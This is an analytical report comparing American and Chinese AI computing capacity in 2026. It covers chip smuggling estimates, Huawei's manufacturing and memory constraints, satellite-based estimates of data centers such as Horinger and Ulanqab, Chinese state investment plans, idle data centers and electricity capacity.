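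Nobody publishes a national count of working chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips when the manufacturer delivers them, which can be weeks or months before they are installed. ChinaTalk doesn't subtract chips that have burned out, and Nvidia doesn't service large clusters of smuggled chips. But researchers also miss some Chinese sites. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of verified Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because China discloses little about them.

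Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The similarity to the 72 percent of compute located in the United States is a coincidence, because these companies keep some chips abroad and other companies own chips in the United States. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the high end of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China.

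The American lead is therefore about 7 to 1 by location and 14 to 1 by ownership, counting only those five companies. Including the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad cuts the lead to roughly 5 to 1. This last ratio is the best measure of what Chinese developers can do today, though they could lose the rented compute in a crisis. The ownership ratio is the least useful because it leaves out so much of China's compute.

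### How researchers estimate smuggling

Since October 2022, the United States has barred sales of the most capable AI chips to China, but smugglers have obtained them through front companies in other countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China.

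Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways, because every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. On the supply side, it added up public allegations from indictments and news investigations and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about 90 percent of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. In the other, reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported.

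Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators detect about 25 percent of the trade, though the rate could be from 10 to 80 percent. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000.

The other calculation starts with the black market in China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gives a median of 700,000. A computer simulation repeatedly drew values from all these ranges and combined the results, giving more weight to the supply side because it rests on specific cases.

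The weak point in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is the detection rate, which it based partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. The same allegations imply eight times as much smuggling if 10 percent of it is detected as they do if 80 percent is. Other estimates look similar but aren't independent. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk extended that estimate into 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed several of its assumptions about dealers.

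Trade statistics also make large-scale smuggling hard to doubt. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on that route. But even 1.6 million H100-equivalents of smuggled chips would be only about 8 percent of the world's compute, so no plausible amount of smuggling would bring China close to the United States in computing power.

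### Why China can't make enough chips

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with memory that feeds them data. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has trouble getting enough of both.

Nvidia's logic dies come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei depends mainly on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Export controls prevent SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. With older machines, SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower, costs more and is more prone to error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, fits 224 million.

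Defects make large dies especially expensive. Suppose 70 percent of dies the size of a phone chip, 137 square millimeters, work. At the same rate of defects per square millimeter, about 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies would work (0.7 raised to the power of 800/137). Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each. Its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. By the same formula, that change would raise the share of working dies from 18 percent to 35 percent, though the smaller dies have less silicon for calculation. These rates are only illustrative, but *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cited reports that fewer than half of SMIC's dies worked, compared with 90 percent of TSMC's.

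Memory is an even tighter limit for now. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the logic die. Three companies outside China, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply Nvidia. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity.

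Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. It expects only 240,000 of them, or 16 percent, to use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in China. Half would use a slower kind of memory that is easier to get, another 430,000 would use stockpiled or previously smuggled HBM, and about 80,000 would use newly smuggled HBM.

Huawei's finished chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. In the low-precision arithmetic that developers increasingly use, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027.

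Software widens the gap further, in a way that H100-equivalents don't measure. Developers have written AI programs for Nvidia's CUDA software for well over a decade, and many have found Huawei's equivalent, CANN, unstable and poorly documented. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

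### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce AI chips with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million. Nvidia will make about four times as many chips, and its average chip will do nearly seven times as much computing. Huawei's total would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the end of Epoch AI's range most favorable to Huawei.

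The projections depend mainly on how much memory Huawei can get.

| Year | Assumption about Huawei's memory | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | All sources, including stockpiles and smuggling | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| 2028 | Only HBM made in China | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028 | Ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic HBM | About 11 million | About 11% |
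| 2030 | Very rapid growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The forecast of 1 million for 2028 is probably too low because it leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's production this year. Huawei's published plans don't include more of these chips, but that could change in a shortage. Huawei also brought forward parts of its plans in September 2026. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) accounted for the faster schedule and still expected Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia through 2030.

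The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) claims an even larger gap in an article that argues for keeping export controls. It says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's numbers, since a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia will make this year. Epoch AI explains its model in much more detail, and the gap it estimates is large even without CFR's exaggeration.

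The gap between Nvidia and Huawei also differs from the gap between the United States and China. Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's domestic AI compute, so including its Chinese rivals would raise the 2026 figure to roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia sells to the whole world, but it is not the only American supplier. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, almost twice what all Chinese designers will produce in the whole year.

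Delaying data centers in the United States will not ease any of China's manufacturing limits. CXMT will increase its memory production at about the same pace with or without a delay. Domestic chips would therefore help China gain during a delay only through the production it would have had anyway, around a million H100-equivalents a year. Smuggling, rented chips and permitted imports of Nvidia's H200 could add to that.

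### Horinger, seen from above

Huawei has one of China's largest AI data centers at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity by counting cooling equipment in satellite images. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the computers below can use.

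The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In the north zone, one building has only three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbor has no visible cooling. Cottier and Bye concluded that the north zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of computing.

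They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what seems to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, colored ghosting around the fans shows that the blades were turning. Three buildings appeared to be operating by August 2026, and the fourth was due to start by December.

Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips by matching each building's opening date with the chips Huawei was selling about four months earlier. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100s, so the total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power in use for computing at 170 megawatts.

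The four buildings could support 286 megawatts, but Epoch AI expects them to use only 216 when the last one opens. It assumes that about 24 percent of the racks will be empty, the rate reported for the surrounding development zone. A chip shortage would leave racks empty, but weak demand could too.

The largest AI data center in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. In August it had 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, and Horinger had about 7 percent as much. Epoch AI's more recent count shows that Colossus 2 has grown to 1,475,000, which lowers Horinger's percentage to 5.5.

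| Site | Chips | Power for computing | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 108,000 | 490 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 |

Horinger uses 14 percent as much power as Colossus 2 but gets only 5.5 percent as much computing. Nvidia's latest chips do about two and a half times as much computing per megawatt as Huawei's 2025 chips. The Alibaba site, though, can run finished models much better than its total in H100-equivalents indicates. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* identifies the site's chips as H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with export controls by cutting calculation speed while keeping fast memory.

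Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger Chinese site than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may be using. Epoch AI expects it to reach 341,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027, and Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028. The world's largest site had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 100,000 a month later, according to Epoch AI. By that measure, China's biggest data centers are a little over two years behind.

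These estimates have large margins of error. About 80 percent of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, and the type of chip adds more uncertainty. Even at the top of its estimated range, Horinger would have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's compute.

Chip supply also limits China's next large projects. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia that will eventually use power on a gigawatt scale, and that the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Shilov (2026) reported in September that Huawei had postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home.

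### Evidence that the gap is smaller

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips so closely that they work almost as one machine. Huawei sells a system that links 384, planned to ship one with 8,192 in late 2026, and has announced another with 15,488. Epoch AI considers linking chips the area where Huawei is most competitive.

Connecting more chips can slow communication between them. In Nvidia's system, every chip can communicate with every other at full speed, but in Huawei's largest systems, messages between distant chips pass through shared connections that can become congested. Good software can limit this by keeping most traffic between neighboring chips, but Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works.

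Chinese developers also design models to suit the chips they have. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether that was possible. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. Under a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token. With 35 trillion tokens, that comes to about 10^25 calculations. If every parameter had been active, LongCat would have needed about 33 times as many.

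Cunningham estimates that 50,000 older Huawei chips, or similar ones, could complete the training run in about 33 days, and finds Meituan's account feasible. Meituan did not disclose how long the run took or how much time it lost to failures. Still, Meituan's result is much better than DeepSeek's failed attempt with R2, and it shows that Chinese chips can train large models.

How far Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's depends on the task. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that four Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip. Cunningham finds this about right for running models, where memory speed often matters more than calculation speed, but he estimates that training the most advanced models takes eight or ten Huawei chips for each Nvidia chip. He also estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT uses about as much electricity per token as Nvidia's GB300 when running a model, so newer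 Huawei sites should compare better with American ones than Horinger does.

Cunningham calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days for a training run the size of the one he estimates for Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, while 50,000 GB300s would need about five. A Chinese developer could wait 49 days, but a chip shortage probably hurts most during the experiments before the final run. Those experiments need the same scarce chips, and the final run may be a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a model.

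Another Chinese chipmaker, Iluvatar CoreX, says its Tiangai 300 beats Nvidia's H200 on some measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). But beating the H200 on some measures is little evidence that a company can make a million chips.

Official Chinese figures for AI computing power support outside estimates and do not reveal a large hidden stock. In May 2026, Trivium China (2026) reported that Inner Mongolia had 277,000 petaflops of AI compute, about 17 percent of the national total, which implies about 1.6 million petaflops for the country. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, and an H100 does about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic. If officials are counting 16-bit calculations, as seems likely, China's total was about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. China Daily gives a slightly higher number for Inner Mongolia and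 a lower share, one-seventh, which imply a national total of about 2.1 million. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China, 1.8 million, falls between the two.

### What could change after 2030

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Putting two layers of transistors on the same area of silicon could give its chips the density of a much more advanced process without the lithography machines Huawei can't buy. China has long experience in assembling and packaging chips, and export controls don't cover much of the equipment for bonding dies together. Huawei is starting with phone chips and reports that its first stacked chip is 54 percent denser and uses 41 percent less power.

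AI chips are much harder to stack because they are bigger and hotter. If 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies work and Huawei can't test them before bonding, only about 1 percent of two-die stacks will have two working dies. Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in its AI chips until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser dies in 2028.

Other limits could loosen around then. Chinese-made advanced lithography machines would remove the main restriction on SMIC, but Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce them until after 2030. CXMT could have ten times as much HBM capacity in 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei's software, CANN, may also improve quickly, because the shortage of Nvidia chips forces Chinese developers to use it and report its faults.

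An American delay in the next three years would therefore come when China is least able to make its own chips. China might be able to benefit much more if local opposition were still holding back American data centers in the early 2030s.

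## What Chinese state investment in data centers buys

To gain from an American delay, China would need money as well as chips. On June 9, 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that the government was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers over five years. However, the totals in the news often mix several forms of Chinese state investment.

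### How the state pays

China's central plans mostly direct money that others provide. The 15th Five-Year Plan, the main guide to Chinese policy for 2026 to 2030, calls for a nationwide computing network and very large AI clusters. It also supports government purchases of computing services, according to Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

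State-owned telecom companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom build and run their own data centers. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that China Mobile is building gigawatt-scale data center parks. Because these companies sell computing to customers, they would probably have built some of this capacity without a state plan.

Local governments offer tax breaks, cheap rent and subsidies. Many also give AI companies vouchers to pay for computing time. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, describes a newer subsidy of up to 50 percent on electricity for data centers that use Chinese chips.

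China's benchmark lending rates are at record lows of 3 to 3.5 percent, and Triolo says some major banks aimed to increase their loans to innovative companies by around 30 percent. But cheap credit helps only if companies want to borrow, and new bank loans of all kinds fell 17 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026).

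Procurement rules direct spending without increasing it. *China Plans $295 Billion AI Investment Focused on Interconnected Network* notes that earlier guidance required state-supported data centers to use Chinese AI chips. This requirement guarantees sales for Huawei and its domestic rivals, but each yuan buys less computing than it would if the data centers could use Nvidia's chips.

One data center can be counted in several of these categories. Suppose China Telecom borrows a billion yuan from a state bank to build a data center on land that a city rents to it cheaply. The same billion could count toward a national plan, the company's own spending, the bank's technology loans and the city's list of signed investments. Adding those figures would give four billion yuan for one data center.

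### Eastern Data, Western Computing

In 2022, the government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a program to spread data centers across the country. At the time, the east had 80 percent of China's computing power and the west had 70 percent of its renewable energy. The program designated eight national hubs. Three surround Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and a fourth covers the inland cities of Chengdu and Chongqing. The other four are Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia.

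Private companies such as Alibaba build in the hubs alongside the state telecom companies. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) reports that hub status brings investment and preferential access to digital infrastructure. It also brings targets for energy efficiency and for the share of data center capacity that customers use.

The national computing network in the new Five-Year Plan is supposed to let customers anywhere use these distant sites. A customer submits a job to a scheduling platform, which sends it over fiber-optic cables to a suitable data center based on the job's urgency, the customer's budget and the chips needed. *China Steps up Efforts to Build Integrated Nationwide Computing Power Network* (2026), an article on the Hunan provincial government's website, compares this to a highway where remote surgery gets the emergency lane, while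 AI training and film rendering can wait in regular traffic.

Distance alone is a small problem for most AI work. China Mobile's Hubei branch says data takes 10 milliseconds to travel between Wuhan and the national hubs, a delay that a chatbot user would not notice. Moving huge amounts of data is harder, and The Strategist reports that some remote regions lacked the cables for it.

Mismatched chips may be a bigger obstacle, because an idle Huawei cluster may be no use to a customer whose programs run only on Nvidia chips. *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, in Tom's Hardware, describes mismatched hardware as a key hurdle.

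By June 2026, a test platform in Shenzhen could monitor about 72 percent of China's AI computing capacity. But monitoring a data center doesn't give the state network the right to use its spare chips, and Bloomberg found it unclear how the network would work with private companies' data centers.

Whether the program has moved much computing west is also in dispute. Official figures put over 80 percent of AI capacity in the eight hubs, but these include the ones around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. ChinaTalk's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* concludes that most of the new capacity has gone to the outskirts of rich cities. It cites a 2025 ranking of provinces by data center capacity in which Hebei, which surrounds Beijing, comes first, followed by the coastal provinces of Guangdong and Jiangsu, then Guizhou and Inner Mongolia.

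The research firm BloombergNEF found that more than half of China's planned data center capacity was in the north and northwest. It expects that region to overtake Beijing, Shanghai and the other established centers by 2028. This need not contradict the earlier finding, which describes what China had already built by 2025. The shift makes more sense for AI training than for the ordinary cloud computing that filled most older data centers.

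### The 2 trillion yuan plan

The plan Bloomberg described would pay for more of this network. State telecom companies would operate most of the data centers, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds, with some from bank loans and private investors. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the plan was still in early discussions and could change.

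They also said the government wanted to connect the scattered data centers by 2028. TechRadar's *Like with EV, China could flood its market* had already reported the same target for public computing power in July 2025.

The amount wasn't new either. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials gave the 2 trillion yuan figure in January 2025, when they published guidelines for building data infrastructure. The two figures may not cover the same spending, since officials in 2025 were projecting the total investment that the guidelines would bring about, whereas Bloomberg's sources excluded spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. But Trivium is probably right that the plan is not a sudden increase. The plan also can't be a response to New York's pause, which came 18 months after officials first gave the number.

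Chinese agencies have since given larger totals. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, expects 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Its spokesperson said the money would come mainly from companies. In September, the industry ministry put the total for all information infrastructure at 3.8 trillion yuan, according to Ma's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026). The two agencies must be counting differently, because the ministry's total is smaller even though it covers a broader category.

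The largest total, 25 trillion yuan, covers six kinds of infrastructure, including water systems, underground pipes and logistics. Caixin's *China's Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (2026) reported in August that planners were still working out how to finance it.

Trivium compares the 2 trillion yuan plan, which comes to about $60 billion a year, with the $760 billion that American hyperscalers were due to invest in 2026. The table makes the same comparison for the other totals.

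| What the total covers | Total | Per year | Share of American hyperscalers' $760 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| State plan for data centers (2 trillion yuan) | $295 billion over five years | $59 billion | 8% |
| State plan with power grid work (5 trillion yuan) | About $738 billion over five years | $148 billion | 19% |
| Computing networks, mainly company money (4 trillion yuan) | $589 billion over five years | $118 billion | 16% |
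| All information infrastructure (3.8 trillion yuan) | $566 billion over five years | $113 billion | 15% |
| Six infrastructure networks (25 trillion yuan) | $3.7 trillion over five years | $740 billion | 97% |
| China's top internet companies | $70 billion in 2026 | $70 billion | 9% |

The last row is a Goldman Sachs projection cited in Introl's *China Activates 1,243-Mile AI Computing Network*. Adding it to the state plan gives about $129 billion a year, close to the planning agency's $118 billion, which probably already includes much of the private spending. China therefore plans to spend roughly a sixth as much per year as American hyperscalers spent in 2026.

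The comparison is rough. The hyperscalers' figure includes their investments outside the United States and some unrelated to AI, but it leaves out other American builders such as SpaceX. Bloomberg gives a slightly lower figure, $725 billion. A dollar also buys more construction in China, where labor is cheaper, but that doesn't lower the price of computing equipment, which is most of the cost.

### Ulanqab

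The best example of fast construction is Ulanqab, a city of fewer than 2 million people in Inner Mongolia, about 350 kilometers northwest of Beijing. By the end of 2025, it had attracted 84 data center projects, according to Caixin's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026), and Alibaba runs nearly half of the city's data centers. By the end of August 2026, the city had 109 projects. In October, Zhang Yiyi (2026) reported in *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* that nearly 30,000 construction workers were building 22 of the projects in the city's high-tech zone.

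The signed agreements in Ulanqab cover more than 7 million server racks, according to People's Daily's *Grassland city in N China's Inner Mongolia* (2026). Zhang reports that the city has built 720,000 racks and is operating 460,000. If all three counts use the same unit, only about a tenth of the promised racks exist, and over a third of those are not yet running. Like requests to connect to the grid in Texas, these agreements are a poor guide to what developers will build.

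The electricity used by Ulanqab's data centers supports the count of operating racks. Chinese regulators treat one rack as equivalent to 2.5 kilowatts, so 460,000 racks could use about 1.15 gigawatts. The data centers used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, an average of about 0.92 gigawatts, and more racks have opened since. Together, the city's data centers therefore use about as much power as Colossus 2, the largest data center in the United States.

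The city's data centers do much less computing than Colossus 2. Local authorities report 190,000 petaflops, which is about 190,000 H100-equivalents if they are counting 16-bit calculations. That is 13 percent of Colossus 2's total. Much of the difference is due to the chips, although some of the city's electricity also goes to ordinary cloud servers.

Construction in Ulanqab is also somewhat slower than its promoters claim. Caixin says a data center usually takes 6 to 12 months to build in China, compared with 12 to 24 in the United States, and that a prefabricated one in Ulanqab can be ready in 100 days. But Epoch AI used satellite images to track the company VNET's campus there, and found that the first building opened about 15 months after land clearing began in March 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the buildings in the eastern part of the campus took roughly a year each, and that those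 in the western part will take about two.

A well-run American project can match that once construction begins. China seems to save more time before construction. VNET announced its agreement with the city in the same month that it started clearing land, while an American developer could spend years on permits and a grid connection. But The Star reports that in some parts of China, the grid infrastructure takes longer to build than the data center itself.

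Public opposition has not visibly slowed data center construction in Ulanqab. A CBS News correspondent who reported on the boom in November described it as "smooth sailing" for Chinese AI companies (*While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom*, CBS News, 2026). Some residents are pleased. In the Bloomberg article that The Star carried, a woman named Yin, whose family sells lunches to construction workers, asked, "How can this not be good?"

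That doesn't show that everyone agrees. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* notes that China tightly controls dissent, especially about central government policy, so residents who object have few safe ways to say so. They could have reasons to object. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) raises the question of whether a drought-prone region has enough water for the boom. In Guizhou, which started building data centers earlier, the economy grew an average of 7.4 percent a year over the past decade, but wage growth was the second lowest in the country.

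### Idle data centers

China has also built many data centers that it hardly uses. Irene and Nick cite an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily about an AI data center more than 20 kilometers outside a western city. The center had filled fewer than half of its racks, and its servers were working at less than 30 percent of capacity. It cost over 30 million yuan ($4.4 million) a year to run. According to the article, nearly 150 AI data centers were operating in China by late 2024, nearly 400 more were planned or under construction, and developers were building blindly.

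In May 2026, The Strategist reported that some data centers in western China were using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity, while policy called for at least 60 percent. The China Bulletin gives a similar figure for some AI data centers. Both describe the worst cases without giving a national average.

Demand has also grown since the first reports of idle centers. By official figures, Chinese AI models processed about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and 140 trillion a day in March 2026, or 1,400 times as many. Chinese developers can be short of compute while data centers sit idle, because many of the idle ones have outdated Nvidia chips or unreliable Chinese ones, or are too small and scattered for the work developers need.

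Local officials had good reason to build anyway, because a data center counted as investment and raised local economic output as soon as construction began, whether or not customers came. Provinces that were not hubs built them too. Shaanxi built 22 large ones with the help of subsidies, hoping to become a hub later. President Xi Jinping has publicly questioned whether every province needs to develop AI and computing power.

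Beijing has responded with restrictions of its own. New guidance reportedly bars local governments and state companies from building data centers with fewer than 1,000 racks, requires advance approval for medium-sized ones, and confines large ones to the national hubs. Projects outside the hubs lose subsidies and access to the grid. A developer that misreports a project's size can't propose another for three years. Beijing has also told cities not to add large data centers if their existing ones run at less than half capacity.

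China and hundreds of American communities are both limiting data center construction, but for different reasons. China's planners want to stop waste, and they still allow large projects in the hubs.

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks the United States should learn from China's mistakes. She argues in *Democracy vs data centers* (2026) that democratic opposition helps prevent wasteful overbuilding. Opposition may sometimes do that, but opponents in Michigan or Virginia don't choose which projects to fight based on whether anyone will use them, so they can just as easily stop a data center that already has customers. American companies also have a stronger reason than Chinese officials to avoid idle data centers, because the companies are mostly spending their own money.

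Idle data centers may still be useful. An article in Sixth Tone compares them to unused fiber-optic cables that customers later used, and suggests that operators could refit them for new services. A large building with power and cooling would give China a head start if better chips became available. Small data centers in remote places would help much less. The industry ministry's new plan even calls for building information infrastructure "with moderate overcapacity."

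### What the money can't buy

The Chinese state is good at providing land, power and permission in the same place at the same time. It can also make companies build where the grid has spare capacity. It is much worse at predicting how much computing customers will want, where they will want it and on which chips. The national network is partly an attempt to make up for those poor predictions by finding uses for existing data centers.

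Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, thinks this focus makes sense because the state can do little more to speed up research on advanced chips but can reduce waste. Only about 28 percent of Chinese computing runs on shared cloud services, compared with 60 percent in the United States, because government agencies and state companies often keep their own servers. Moving that work to large cloud providers would let China do more with the chips it has, whether or not the United States slows down.

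China appears to have enough money already to buy every AI chip it can make. Epoch AI estimates that VNET's Ulanqab campus cost $8.4 billion and holds 108,000 H100-equivalents, or about $78,000 for each. At that price, the $129 billion a year from the state plan and the internet companies would pay for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. China's chip designers will produce about 1.1 million in total in 2026. The real gap may be smaller, because some of the money will go to ordinary servers and networks, and some companies will find foreign chips. Until China can make more chips, extra spending would mostly raise chip prices or add empty racks.

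Even meeting the government's own goal would leave China far behind. The industry ministry wants AI computing power to grow from 2,185 exaflops to 9,800 by 2030. If it is counting 16-bit calculations, the target equals 9.8 million H100s, less than half of what Nvidia will produce in 2026 alone.

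## Whether China's electricity surplus gives it an advantage in AI

China is short of AI chips but not of electricity. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and some leaders in the American AI industry think this could decide the race. Elon Musk predicted in January 2026 that companies everywhere except China would soon be "producing more chips than we can turn on," according to Bloomberg's *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to AI* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has compared AI to a five-layer cake with energy at the bottom, and noted that China has twice as much energy as the United States.

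### What a gigawatt of new capacity can supply

A power plant's nameplate capacity is the most power it can produce under ideal conditions. Most comparisons between China and the United States use capacity because governments publish it. Generation is the energy a plant produces over time, measured in kilowatt-hours. A 1-gigawatt plant running at full power all year would generate 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, but real plants generate less because they sometimes stop for repairs, lack sun or wind, or have no buyers for their electricity.

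Grid operators worry most about the few hours when demand is highest. The reserve margin is the generating capacity available beyond peak demand, as a percentage of that peak. A grid with 115 gigawatts available and a peak of 100 gigawatts has a 15 percent margin, which is the usual minimum target according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026).

A data center can use only the power that local lines and substations can deliver to its site at a given hour. Spare power in Gansu, in the northwest, cannot supply a data center near Shanghai unless a transmission line with unused capacity connects the two.

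A solar farm with a nameplate capacity of 1 gigawatt generates 4.8 gigawatt-hours a day if its panels average 20 percent of their maximum output. That is a fifth of the 24 gigawatt-hours a 1-gigawatt data center needs each day, or enough to run a 200-megawatt data center around the clock. But the farm generates nearly all of its electricity in about ten hours of daylight, so batteries would have to store 2.8 gigawatt-hours each day to run the smaller data center for the other 14 hours, and more to get through cloudy weeks.

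Grid planners discount solar farms without batteries even more. PJM, the largest American grid, counts on 13 percent of solar's nameplate capacity when supply is tight, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, an early 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. PJM would therefore count the 1-gigawatt solar farm as 130 megawatts. The paper gives shares of 34 percent for onshore wind, 78 percent for gas, 84 percent for coal and 95 percent for nuclear.

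American nameplate capacity grew by 172 gigawatts after 2010, to 1,318 gigawatts. But when CSIS applied PJM's percentages to the whole country, it found that effective capacity had stagnated and might have fallen, because wind and solar farms had replaced coal plants.

### How much each country has added

Reports on the AI race often say that China added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity in a single year. Bloomberg attributes this figure, for 2025, to China's National Energy Administration. It is consistent with the official totals in Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* (2026), which put China's capacity at 3,890 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up 16.1 percent in a year. That implies an increase of about 540 gigawatts. The 429 gigawatts that OpenAI cited in its letter to the White House was added in 2024.

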